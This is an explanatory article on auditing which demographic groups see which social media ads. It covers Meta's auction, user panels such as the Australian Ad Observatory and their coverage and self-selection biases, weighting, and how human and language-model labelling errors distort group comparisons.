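# Measuring which demographic groups see which ads on social platforms: user panels, coverage and intensity, and what they can show

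## How a platform decides who sees an ad

Social platforms such as Facebook and Instagram earn most of their revenue from advertising, and they choose ads separately for each user. Differences in who sees which ads can matter a good deal when they follow age, gender, income or race. For example, one group may see more ads for jobs or flats, and another more ads for gambling. One way to measure these differences is with a user panel, a group of recruits who let researchers record the ads they see and who provide their own demographic details.

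Interpreting a panel's results requires knowing how ads reach people. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of which users may see an ad, and ad delivery is the platform's choice of which of those users are actually shown it. Much of the research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Meta's system is the main example here.

### What the advertiser sets

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the process of running an ad into two stages, creation and delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the content (headline, text, an image or video, a link), chooses an audience, and states what it will pay. It also chooses an objective, such as making a brand known, drawing visits to a website or selling something.

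The advertiser's objective helps determine who sees an ad. In its *Bidding overview*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, Meta explains that it uses the advertiser's optimisation goal to decide which people get an ad. If the goal is app installations, the ad goes to people who are more likely to install the app. Changing the goal to plain reach could change who sees the ad, even if the targeting stays the same.

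An ad's audience can be as wide as every adult in a country or as narrow as a few hundred people. Advertisers can choose users by age, gender, location, and attributes that the platform infers from what people do. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2022) reports over 240,000 such attributes on Facebook. Advertisers can also upload a list of customers, reach people who have visited their website, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of users who resemble an existing list. The users who meet the final combination of criteria make up the eligible audience.

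Many advertisers use few of the available targeting options. Chouaki and colleagues had 890 US users install a browser tool that collected their Facebook ads between November 2020 and January 2021. Only 32% of the small and medium-sized businesses in the data, and 30% of the large ones, had targeted any ad using something more specific than generic traits such as age, gender and location. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) similarly reports that 75.3% of a group of ads on sensitive subjects, including alcohol and gambling, had no interest targeting.

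Meta has since automated more of the choice. Its Advantage+ tools, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes them, ask the advertiser for an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and Meta's system works out who sees which version, where and at what price. In a campaign like that the eligible audience may be most of a country's users, and the advertiser's targeting then explains rather little about who saw the ad. (The trade often uses the word "targeting" for the platform's part as well. Chouaki and colleagues, for instance, call it "algorithmic-driven micro-targeting". The two need separate names, because the whole difficulty lies in telling them apart.)

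### The auction

Each time a user's feed has room for an ad, the platform chooses from all the ads whose eligible audience includes that user. On Meta's platforms, a first stage called retrieval cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Larger models then rank those that remain. The newest ranking model, which Meta put into service on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, uses long records of a user's past behaviour and still returns its choice in under a second (Meta, 2026).

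An auction between the ads settles the result. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule by which Meta scores each competing ad:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the ad, partly from the feedback of people who have viewed or hidden it. The ad with the highest total value gets the slot, so the highest bidder does not always win, as Instagram tells its users on a help page. Usually the advertiser sets only a budget, Meta bids on its behalf for each user, and the advertiser never learns what those bids were.

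Suppose a college advertises a course for electricians to all adults in one city and bids $2 a click. The platform estimates a 1.5% chance that Daniel will click on the ad and a 0.5% chance that Maria will. A shoe shop bids $1 a click for the same two people, and the platform estimates a 2% chance that each will click on its ad. If the two ads have equal quality scores, only the first part of the formula matters. The shop's ad scores 2 cents for each person, while the college's ad scores 3 cents for Daniel and 1 cent for Maria, so the college wins the chance to show its ad to Daniel but not to Maria. If the platform's estimates for the course are higher for men than for women across the city, most of the people who see the ad will be men, even though the college bid the same amount for everyone and never mentioned gender.

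Ali and colleagues note that platforms also avoid showing one advertiser's ads to the same person in quick succession and try to spread a budget over the days of a campaign, and that the platforms document neither practice well. The general pattern also holds beyond Meta. Google's *The ad auction* lists the bid, the quality of the ad and website, and the competitiveness of the auction among the factors that determine an ad's position on a page of search results.

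The users who see the ad are its actual audience. In the example, Daniel and Maria are both in the eligible audience, but only Daniel is in the actual audience. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms made the users who saw housing ads differ by sex and estimated race from the users eligible to see them. In a June 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to reduce this difference, under court oversight through 27 June 2026.

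Imana and colleagues describe the exact measure of the gap that the settlement required. It is based on impressions, where an impression is one showing of one ad to one user. Each group's share of the ad's impressions is compared with its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received over the previous thirty days. The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences. If 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, while the eligible audience's impressions split evenly, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Closing it would require moving a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men.

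Two features of this measure matter for panels. Its baseline counts impressions, not people, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones, and a difference between groups in time spent on the app does not register as a gap. The measure also needs the eligible audience as a point of comparison. Meta has that information, but a panel generally records only the ads that reached its members, not the ads that could have reached them but lost the auction.

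### Skew and its possible sources

Skew is a difference between demographic groups in their exposure to an ad or a kind of ad, whatever the cause. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), for example, uses a narrower definition, in which ad delivery is skewed if an ad goes disproportionately to some groups although the advertiser meant to reach a balanced audience. That definition suits a campaign like the one in the paper, whose advertiser was a partner in the research. It is less useful to a researcher who sees an ad in someone else's feed and doesn't know what audience the advertiser intended.

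Suppose the electricians' course did reach far more men than women. The difference could have come from any of these:

- Advertiser targeting: the college asked for men, or for people with an interest that more men than women have.
- Delivery optimisation: the platform predicted more clicks from men and sent the ad their way.
- Competition from other advertisers: somebody else was paying more to reach women, and the college lost auctions for women that it would otherwise have won.
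- The user's own behaviour: men in the city spent more time in the app, or clicked more often on ads about trades, and so received more of them.
- Audience composition: the men on the platform were younger than the women, say, and a difference between age groups showed up as one between genders.

Direct evidence shows that delivery and competition can each skew an ad's audience without targeting. In 2019 Ali and colleagues ran identical ads to the same target audience on Facebook and changed only the daily budget, from $1 up to $50. The actual audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach and low bidders tend to lose the auctions for them. They then held the budget and target audience fixed and changed the content. On average, an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one about cosmetics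 reached an audience that was over 90% female. Meta has since rebuilt its system, so these percentages may not hold today. But bids and predicted responses still decide its auction, and Corpus and Koenecke found a similar problem on Google. A US state agency wanted its ads for small-business support to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 its Google Search campaigns leaned towards users whom Google had labelled male.

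The five sources also overlap, because users' behaviour enters the process at several points. What people do online places them in the interest categories that advertisers can pick from, which affects who is eligible to see an ad. It also feeds into the estimated action rate. Instagram says that its models may consider a user's activity both on and off Meta's services. And people who open the app more often take part in more auctions. If men see more ads for electricians' courses because men click on them more, the difference comes, in a sense, from both the users and the platform. Corpus and Koenecke count differing engagement rates among the core drivers of skewed delivery. They cite work by Baumann and colleagues which implies that where groups' engagement rates do differ, even a perfectly accurate prediction would leave delivery uneven.

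However, a platform can predict who will respond to an ad before anyone has reacted to it. In the bodybuilding and cosmetics experiment, the skew was there from the start of the run, before viewers had had much chance to respond. Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook was automatically classifying each ad's content and using the result to decide who saw it. Maria may not see the ad for the course because she has ignored a dozen ads like it, or because the system has grouped her with other people who did.

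### What outsiders can see

Nobody outside the company can watch this process. Each feed is private to its user, and an ad disappears once the user has scrolled past it and the page has refreshed, so researchers cannot look it up later as they could an ad in an old newspaper. Advertisers see delivery totals, but only for their own ads. When Ali and colleagues did their work, Facebook broke these totals down by age, gender and location but not by race. Users see every ad in their own feed but cannot compare that feed with anyone else's. According to Chouaki and colleagues, even the platform's explanation of why a user saw an ad covers only the advertiser's part in the decision.

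Researchers have found four places to stand:

- User panels record the ads that real people receive in their own feeds.
- Bought test ads put the researcher in the advertiser's seat, with the platform's report on who saw each ad.
- Automated accounts are invented users, run by software, whose feeds the researcher can record.
- Platform records are the data on ads and their audiences that companies publish or hand over.

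Of these, only the panel shows all the ads that real people with known characteristics received, from every advertiser. That makes it the natural tool for studying a kind of ad, such as gambling ads, rather than a single campaign. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used a panel this way in *When Ads Become Profiles*, with over 435,000 ad impressions from 891 Australian Facebook users. The aim of such an audit is to find out whether members of one group saw more ads of a given kind than members of another, and by how much.

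Whether groups saw different ads and why they did are separate questions, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart. Chen and colleagues describe the differences they found as "algorithmic biases", a phrase that already assumes a cause, though they also name separating advertiser intent from platform-driven bias as a key challenge for audits that only observe. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), a study of election ads based on Meta's delivery data, reports that younger audiences in Florida received a disproportionate share of ads about affordable housing, while ads about abortion skewed towards older audiences. It does not treat either pattern as evidence of what advertisers intended, because the data describe the audience reached and not the full targeting. Panel data have the same limit. A panel would record that the ad for the electricians' course appeared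 in Daniel's feed and not in Maria's, but the record would look much the same whichever of the five sources caused the difference.

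## User panels: who joins and what is recorded

A panel can show that an ad reached one person and not another only if both let researchers' software read their feeds. On Facebook, that software has usually been a browser extension, a small program that members add to a browser such as Chrome and that can read the pages the browser opens. The Australian Ad Observatory, which supplied the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, used one. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making across several Australian universities, opened the Observatory in October 2021 to any adult in Australia who used Facebook.

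### From a sponsored post to a row of data

Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report*, explain how the extension works, and ADM+S's *Participant Information for QUT Research Project* (2021) sets out what members agreed to. The process runs as follows:

1. The member consents on an online form and answers a questionnaire on age, gender, location, education, income, employment and party preference. The software files the answers under a random ID and never asks for a name.
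2. While the member browses Facebook on a computer, the extension searches the feed for the label "Sponsored", which marks a paid post. It skips posts from friends.
3. When it finds the label, it copies the ad's text and pictures, the advertiser's page, the time, and the targeting explanation (Facebook's answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?").
4. It sends the copy to a central server, which stores it under the member's ID. The shared ID links the ad to the questionnaire.
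5. Programs on the server read any words inside the pictures and look for logos, so that researchers can search for, say, every ad that shows a bookmaker's name.

The result is a table with one row for each time an ad appeared in a member's feed. The project calls each row an observation, which is roughly the same as an impression. In 2022 the extension recorded 728,925 observations of 279,450 different ads.

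Two columns of that table, the questionnaire answers and the targeting explanations, are less informative than they look. Members fill in the questionnaire once, when they join, and Chen and colleagues treat the answers as fixed over a two-year period. Someone who lost a job in 2022 still counts as employed in 2023, which matters when asking whether unemployed people see more gambling ads. The targeting explanations are mostly generic. Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Facebook's “Why Am I Seeing This Ad” Feature*, found that age, gender and location appeared most often and interests were also common, but education, relationship status and employment seldom appeared.

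### Facebook's resistance

The search for the "Sponsored" label is the fragile step. Ad blockers look for the same label in order to hide ads, and Facebook disguises its pages to defeat them. Angus and colleagues found the words on ads' buttons jumbled or drawn as graphics instead of text, and they describe similar disguises on the "Sponsored" label. Each new disguise can stop collection until the developers adapt the extension. In 2022 the number of recorded ads fell sharply around July, and there were gaps in September and October.

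A failure that affects every member at once shortens the record but leaves the groups comparable, so failures that affect only some members are more worrying. About a third of the people who signed up seem to have received a different version of Facebook's page, on which the extension never found an ad, and the researchers do not know why. If Facebook assigned the versions at random, the panel only became smaller, but if the version depended on the browser or the age of the account, the missing third may differ from the rest.

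In September 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University released Ad Observer, an extension that copied the ads volunteers saw on Facebook and the explanations of how those ads were targeted. Volunteers could also add basic demographic details. The team mainly wanted to study political advertising before the US presidential election. In October Facebook told the team to stop and to delete its data, because the company's terms forbid automated collection. The team carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the company's own tools for studying ads.

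Facebook argued that the extension gathered information about people who had never agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on their ads anyway. Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the Commission's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

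The Australian project opened two months later. Anyone using such data to follow a trend has to check whether, for instance, a fall in recorded gambling ads reflects less advertising or a change in Facebook's code.

### Who joined

ADM+S reports 1,909 participants and 328,107 unique ads for the first phase, which ended in March 2024. Its press release that July, *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024), gives 357,849 ads from more than 2,000 people. The headcounts can mislead, since a third of those who signed up never sent an ad. The rest contributed very unevenly: one member sent 25,788 observations, about 3.5% of the total for 2022, while 1,052 members sent between one and 1,000 each.

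At first the project recruited through unpaid social media posts and the team's contacts. Membership jumped over a few weeks in April and May 2022, when the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, covered the project in its election reporting and linked to the extension. Angus and colleagues describe the ABC's online news audience as middle-aged or older, left-leaning and university-educated, and the panel looks similar. The table compares the 891 members whom Chen and colleagues kept for analysis with the 2021 census and with first-preference votes at the 2022 federal election.

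| | Panel of 891 | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 62% | 49% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 76% | 26% (aged 15 and over) |
| Labor | 37% | 33% |
| Greens | 35% | 12% |
| Liberal/National | 3% | 24% (Liberals alone) |

The party rows compare questionnaire answers with votes, and 19% of members named no party. Leaving those members out raises the Liberal/National share only to 4%. The 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' paper includes a crude rule that guesses every member is a woman without a degree who supports the Liberal/National Coalition, because those are the most common categories in the population. The rule gets gender right for 36% of panel members, education for 22% and party for 3%.

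Facebook's audience differs from the general population, so a census is not the ideal benchmark for a panel. Angus and colleagues compared their panel with published estimates of Facebook's Australian users and judged it a fair match on age and gender, although it had too few women under 45 and too many men over 55. But they counted observations instead of people, so a member who sent 5,000 ads had as much weight as 50 members who sent 100 each.

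Panel members' politics may also affect which ads the panel records. WWF Australia, Australian Unions and the progressive campaign group GetUp! were among the most frequently observed advertisers in 2022. One would expect advertisers like these in the feeds of Greens and Labor voters with degrees, but all three may also have advertised heavily that year.

### What the record misses

Survey methodologists distinguish two kinds of error in tracking and data-donation studies. The sample may not represent the population being studied, and the data recorded about participants may be incomplete. Incomplete data are easier to overlook, because a table with hundreds of thousands of rows looks complete even when data are missing.

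Phones are the largest gap in coverage. The Australian extension worked only on desktop and laptop computers, while most people use Facebook mainly on a phone. Some ads will rarely reach a laptop, since a betting company that wants people to install its phone app has little reason to pay for space there. In *Uncovering Digital Trace Data Biases* (2024), Bosch, Sturgis and colleagues studied incomplete device coverage using data from commercial web-tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy. More than 70% of participants went online through at least one device or browser that the trackers did not cover, and simulations showed that such gaps often biased estimates of media exposure substantially. The number and type of devices people used explained the gaps better than personal characteristics did. That is mildly reassuring for comparisons between groups, except where the groups use different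 devices, as younger and older adults do.

Ad blockers leave a similar gap in the data. A panel member whose blocker hides sponsored posts on a laptop sends no data, even if they see many ads on their phone. If young men block ads more often than older women do, the young men who remain in the data will not be typical of young men in general.

The researchers' own filters remove more data. Chen and colleagues began with over 700,000 observations from more than 2,000 people and ended with 435,314 observations from 891. Members who could never send an ad probably account for more than half of the people lost. The researchers divided each remaining person's record into visits, starting a new one after any gap of more than 389 seconds between ads. They discarded visits with fewer than three ads or more than fifty, and then anyone with fewer than three visits left. They also dropped ads that consisted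 only of video; 30% of the 2022 observations included some video.

These rules exclude someone who checks Facebook twice a day and sees one ad each time. The filters suited the paper's other aim, testing whether an AI model could infer a person's traits from a sequence of ads. A study of exposure alone would not need all of them, and could usefully report whether the differences it finds between groups remain without them.

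Finally, members may not have looked at every ad in the record, because an extension that reads the page can copy a post they scrolled past. This matters little when studying whom the platform chose to show an ad, since the platform had already made that choice. Estimating the ad's effect on people also requires some measure of attention, especially if one group scrolls faster than another.

### Phones and paid recruits

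The Ad Observatory's second phase, planned for 2024 to 2027, moves to phones. *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, a privacy policy from ADM+S, explains that the app records the screen while the member uses Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, and that image analysis picks out the ads. The member can delete any image before sending the rest. Because the app works from the picture on the screen, jumbled page code should not hide an ad from it. But a screenshot leaves out the targeting explanation, which appears only when the user opens a menu. The app also runs only on Android, so the panel now excludes people with iPhones, who may well differ from Android users in income and age.

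The first results concern the federal election of May 2025. Researchers recruited people in key electorates and collected more than 22,000 ads from their phones in the weeks before the vote, according to QUT (2026), the Brisbane university that led the work. *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025), a set of notes on a conference talk about the study, puts the panel at just over 100 paid participants. About 5% of the ads captured were political on Facebook, 2% on Instagram and almost none on TikTok. An interim count in *What political ads are Australians seeing online?* (Angus, Parker and colleagues, 2025) had put the overall share below 2%, but Bruns reports that most of the political ads came in the last days of the campaign.

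The project has also studied ads for baby formula. Parker, Luong and colleagues (2025) report in *Summary of Infant and Toddler Formula Ads* that more than a quarter of its participants aged 16 to 44 received at least one in 2025. Both sets of figures describe the panel as a whole. The panel has about 100 members, so a comparison between, say, men and women under 35 would rest on a couple of dozen people in each group.

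The second phase also recruits differently. The browser extension accepted any volunteer, while the app's users qualify in advance and are paid. The alcohol-advertising study that the privacy policy covers offers $100 for two weeks of data collection and an interview. ADM+S's *Research seeking young Australians to take part in a digital advertising study* (2025), a call for participants from October, asks for people aged 16 to 24 who have an Android phone and spend more than an hour a day on social media.

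In a full quota design, the researchers decide how many people they need in each group (fifty women over 55 without degrees, for example), pay members to join, and close each group when it is full. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* likewise used a Northeastern University panel of paid recruits with a deliberate mix of demographics. Quotas ensure enough people in groups that few volunteers belong to. The 891 Australian volunteers included only 34 unemployed people looking for work and 45 people who had left school before Year 12, yet some of the study's largest differences in gambling ads involve those two groups.

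The main drawback is cost. Paying 2,000 members $100 each for a fortnight would cost $200,000, whereas the volunteers sent their ads for free, some of them for many months. Quotas also don't remove self-selection within each group, because the fifty women are still those willing to let a university record their screens for a fee.

Members of either kind of panel give up some privacy. ADM+S told its volunteers that the risk of harm from misuse was negligible. But Chen and colleagues later used an AI model to infer members' traits from their ads alone, and it got gender right for about 75% of them and party preference for 40%.

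### When self-selection distorts a comparison

A lopsided panel can still give a valid comparison between groups. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women on Facebook see a gambling ad in a given week. If the men and women who join a panel are typical of their groups in this respect, the panel will show roughly 20% and 10% whether it is 62% male or 90% male. The imbalance affects only the precision of each figure.

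Now suppose that people who join see half as many gambling ads as others of their gender, perhaps because bookmakers are less interested in ABC readers. If 10% of the men on the panel and 5% of the women see one, both figures are too low, but men are still twice as likely as women to see such an ad. The ratio is distorted when the link between joining and exposure differs between the groups. If the men are typical and only the women see half as many as others, the panel will show 20% against 5%, and the ratio will double from two to four purely because of who signed up.

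The desktop requirement probably affects age groups unevenly. Plenty of people in their late sixties read Facebook on a computer, but a 20-year-old who does so is more unusual and may also differ from other 20-year-olds in ways that affect the ads they get. Comparisons between age groups on the Australian panel therefore need more caution than comparisons between, for example, Labor and Greens supporters, most of whom probably joined through the same ABC stories.

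Even an accurate comparison may not hold for people unlike those in the panel. If men see twice as many gambling ads as women among university-educated Greens voters, the ratio could be higher or lower among tradespeople in regional Queensland, and a panel with almost no such tradespeople cannot show which. The claim should therefore be limited to people like those who joined, but the difference within that group is still real.

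### What weighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers usually adjust for a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily and people from overrepresented groups less. For example, an imaginary panel with about as many graduates as the Australian one might include 200 women, drawn from a population where a quarter of women have degrees.

| Women | Share of population | Panel members | Saw a gambling ad | Weight |
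|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 25% | 150 | 15 (10%) | 1/3 |
| Without a degree | 75% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 3 |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Of the 200 women, 30 saw a gambling ad, which is 15% unweighted. Fifteen of those 30 have a weight of 1/3 and the other 15 have a weight of 3, so the weighted figure is (15 × 1/3 + 15 × 3) / 200, or 25%.

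Weighting can remove a false difference between groups. If the men on the same panel had the population's mix of education, and men and women with the same education saw gambling ads equally often, the raw figures would be 25% for men and 15% for women. The whole gap would come from recruitment, and weighting the women by education would close it.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise. By the usual formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 200 weighted women give about as much precision as 86 unweighted women would.

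It also assumes that the 50 women without degrees resemble other women without degrees, which researchers cannot check from the panel alone. Suppose the 50 are mostly ABC readers, and that 50% of all women without degrees on Facebook see a gambling ad, not the panel's 30%. The true figure for women is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%, or 40%. The weighted estimate is still 25%, because weighting has tripled the influence of 50 unrepresentative people. Adjusting for education in a regression has the same problem. Asking more questions at sign-up, for instance about news habits, gambling, or hours spent on a phone, can help, provided that reliable population figures exist for the answers.

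Weighting does not work for very small groups. Each of the 28 Liberal/National supporters on the Australian panel would have to count as nearly eight people for the group to match even the Liberals' 24% of the vote. If half of the 28 had seen a certain kind of ad, the margin of error on that 50% would be about 19 percentage points either way, without accounting for how Coalition voters who volunteer through the ABC may differ from other Coalition voters.

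## Sorting ads into categories

A panel's records show what each ad looked like and who saw it, but not what kind of ad it was. Before comparing how many gambling ads men and women see, researchers have to decide which of several hundred thousand ads count as gambling ads. Some train people to read the ads, some search for brand names, and some use a language model. These methods sometimes put the same ad in different categories, so a finding about gambling ads depends partly on which method the researchers used.

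### Codebooks and brand lists

A codebook is a written set of categories, with definitions and examples, that trained annotators apply to each ad. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* uses a codebook that the researchers drafted from a pilot with seven Facebook users, then revised against Facebook's ad policies and earlier research. Its categories include deceptive ads, clickbait, healthcare ads and "opportunity" ads (jobs, housing, education). Gambling ads fall under "Sensitive: Other", along with ads for alcohol and weight-loss programmes, so the published results do not report them separately.

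Because labelling by hand is slow, the researchers labelled only 32,587 of the 88,509 different ads the panel collected, drawing up to 200 at random per member per month. They labelled the first two months of ads themselves and then trained two students to take over. Each month both students and the first author labelled the same 5% of the ads, and they went over their disagreements whenever agreement was too low.

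The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and random labelling scores about 0. The correction for chance matters because 69% of the ads were neutral, and two people who each applied that label to a random 69% of the ads would both choose it for nearly half of them. The final alpha was 0.726, which means the annotators disagreed about 27% as much as chance would predict.

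That figure covers all the categories together, and some are harder than others. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reports how well trained coders agreed when labelling the same tweets about content moderation. Their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two coders, was 0.88 on whether a tweet was relevant but 0.63 on its stance towards Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Recognising a bookmaker's ad is probably one of the easier tasks, and recognising a deceptive ad one of the harder ones. To judge deception, the Facebook study's annotators visited the advertised website, looked at the advertiser's Facebook page and read reviews. The team avoided machine learning because it could not do these checks. AI agents that browse the web have weakened this objection since 2023, but it still applies to any model that sees only the ad.

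With a brand list, researchers make most of their decisions before they look at any ads. *Unhealthy food advertising on social media* (Northcott, Sievert and colleagues, 2025) used this method on ads from the Australian Ad Observatory. The researchers began with the kinds of food and drink that Australian policy says companies should not promote to children, such as confectionery and fast-food meals. They then listed every brand and retailer with at least 1% of the Australian market for these products and added delivery companies such as Uber Eats. After testing, they had 79 names to search for. They ran the search on a year of ads starting in December 2021, removed irrelevant results by hand and merged pages that belonged to the same business. This left 1,703 different ads from 141 advertisers, which 367 people had seen a total of 5,995 times.

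Young adults, and young men above all, saw more than their share:

| Group | Share of all recorded ad observations | Share of unhealthy food ad observations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 65% | 79% |
| Aged 18–24 | 7% | 19% |
| Men aged 18–24 | 5% | 16% |

Fast food made up 71% of the unhealthy food ads that the young men saw, compared with 50% for the whole dataset. But a few people can dominate these totals. One young man, whom the researchers call Jimmy, saw 201 of the ads, about a fifth of those that reached men his age. Northcott and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of each person's ads that were for unhealthy food, so that Jimmy counts only once. The median was 2.2% for people aged 18 to 24 and 2.8% for young men, higher than for any other group, while 71% of participants saw no unhealthy food ads. The researchers treat the pattern as indicative because the panel was not a random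 sample, and they note that either the advertisers or the platform's algorithms could have produced it.

The findings also depend on which ads the list covered. An ad for McDonald's coffee counted as an unhealthy food ad, as did an ad that showed a brand's logo but no food. The researchers included such ads on purpose because the Australian government was considering whether a ban should cover brands as well as products. By searching the ads' content, they also found other advertisers' promotions, such as a football club's prize draw for people who bought Coca-Cola, which they would have missed by using a list of food companies' pages.

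However, the list left out every business with less than 1% of the market. If older people see more ads for local bakeries and small chocolate makers, the true gap between young and old is smaller than the measured one. The article gives no agreement figure, but one would not reveal this problem, because anyone who ran the same 79 searches would miss the same businesses. Two authors divided up 550 ads from four big advertisers for a closer reading, a third coded a random 10% as a check, and the team discussed the differences.

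### Labels from language models

A language model can label far more ads than a team of annotators. Chen and colleagues labelled every impression in their data by giving each ad's pictures and text to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and telling it to choose one or more of 45 categories from a standard advertising-industry list. To check the output, two people judged the model's categories for 100 ads, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers accepted the categories for 97 ads.

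That is a good overall result, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a rare category. If 2% of ads are for gambling, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, so a model that never used the gambling label would make only about two mistakes. The checkers were also judging labels that Gemini had already assigned, which makes it easy to accept a plausible label or overlook a missing one. In an example from the paper, Gemini labelled an ad seeking homeowners interested in solar energy as home and garden, green, and real estate, and the evaluation marked all three labels as accurate. A count of property ads based on these labels would include that ad. A stricter check would have people label the ads without seeing the model's answers and include extra ads from the categories under study.

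Comparing models with people can set too low a standard when people often disagree with each other. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), people and GPT-4o mini recorded details of events, such as the country where each took place. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement averaged only 55%. The paper concludes that models work well as assistants to human annotators but poorly on their own.

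Newer models are much better, but people still have to define the categories. For *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled the commercial content of YouTube videos aimed at children. The organisers, who included a legal expert, reviewed samples of its labels and revised the definitions and prompts as they went. They narrowed their definition of "direct exhortation" and had the model label the videos for it again. They did not have two people label a sample independently, so they report no figure for agreement between human labellers.

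A model can also generate the categories itself. For *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam collected 8,047 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in October 2024. Software removed near-duplicates and grouped 4,510 of the ads into 73 clusters with similar wording. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, then read five typical ads from each cluster and either assigned the cluster to an existing topic or created a new one. It produced 15 topics, including "voting", "voting rights" and "election integrity", which overlap, and "sewer sale", which came from a local vote in one township.

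Two annotators rated the resulting labels for ten ads at an average of 2.8 out of 5. Their kappa of 0.66 measures how far they agreed on the ratings, not how good the labels were. The researchers also trained standard classifiers on the clusters' topics and tested them on 200 ads they had labelled by hand. The most accurate classifier got 60% right. The best macro F1 score, which gives rare topics as much weight as common ones, was 0.37 out of 1. A different model, Mistral 7B, produced the labels for the paper's comparison of younger and older audiences in Florida, and neither test covered those labels.

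Larger models would probably do better on all of this, but the categories a model builds from one set of ads may not appear in the next. Brady and Islam also warn that the order in which the model reads the clusters may change the result. The method suits a first look at an unfamiliar collection of ads, but for gambling, a researcher needs a category that means the same thing from year to year.

### How errors change a comparison

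Suppose gambling ads are truly 2% of the ads one group sees and 1% of the ads another sees. A labeller finds every gambling ad but also wrongly labels 1% of other ads as gambling.

| Per 10,000 ads | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gambling ads | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Other ads labelled as gambling | 98 | 99 | |
| All ads labelled as gambling | 298 | 199 | 1.5 |

The labeller is right about 99% of the time, yet half the ads it labels as gambling in group B are not gambling ads, and the ratio between the groups has fallen from 2 to about 1.5. The ratio moves towards 1 because false alarms add nearly the same number of ads to both groups. By contrast, if a labeller misses a fifth of the gambling ads in each group but raises no false alarms, it counts 160 and 80, and the ratio is still 2.

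In general, if p is the true share of gambling ads, s the fraction of them that the labeller finds, and f the fraction of other ads it wrongly labels as gambling:

Measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Researchers who know s and f can calculate the true share as (measured share − f) / (s − f). For group A, that gives (2.98% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or 2%. But f is hard to measure accurately enough. If people check 100 ads that are not for gambling and find none with the gambling label, f could still be as high as 3%.

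For a clear-cut category, a false-alarm rate of 1% is probably too high. Gemini mislabeled three ads in a hundred. If each of those ads had one wrong label, and the errors were spread evenly over the 45 categories, fewer than one ad in a thousand would wrongly count as gambling, and the ratio would stay above 1.9. But errors tend to be concentrated among similar categories, where they can make exposure look skewed when it isn't.

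Suppose men and women each see 100 gambling ads in every 10,000 ads. Ads for sports channels and mobile games make up another 2,000 of the men's ads and 500 of the women's. If the labeller finds every gambling ad but also mislabels one in ten of these sports and game ads as gambling, it will count 300 gambling ads for men and 150 for women. Men will seem to see twice as many, even though the labeller used the same method for every ad and had no information about who saw it. Checking a sample of the ads labelled as gambling separately for each group would reveal the error, because about two-thirds of the men's would be wrong, compared with a third of the women's.

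### Three hard cases

Some ads are hard to sort because the category itself is unclear. One example is an ad for a slot-machine game that players cannot win money from. The Facebook codebook names online slot machines as an example of a sensitive ad, so its annotators would probably include the game. A list of licensed bookmakers would miss it. Gemini could choose gambling, another category or both, and the published prompt has no rule for borderline cases. Whether the game belongs depends on the purpose of the study. It may fall outside a legal definition of gambling that requires a cash prize, but it matters to a study of people trying to stop gambling. Reporting the results with and without such games would show how much the choice affects them.

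Researchers also have to decide how much of an ad must be about alcohol for it to count as an alcohol ad. If a model that can give an ad several labels marks a restaurant ad showing a glass of wine as both food and alcohol, that ad counts as much as one for a bottle shop. A search for wine brands would probably miss it. If well-paid people see more restaurant ads, the model's labels will also tend to show them seeing more alcohol ads. A codebook can settle this with a rule, for example that the ad must offer alcohol for sale or name a brand.

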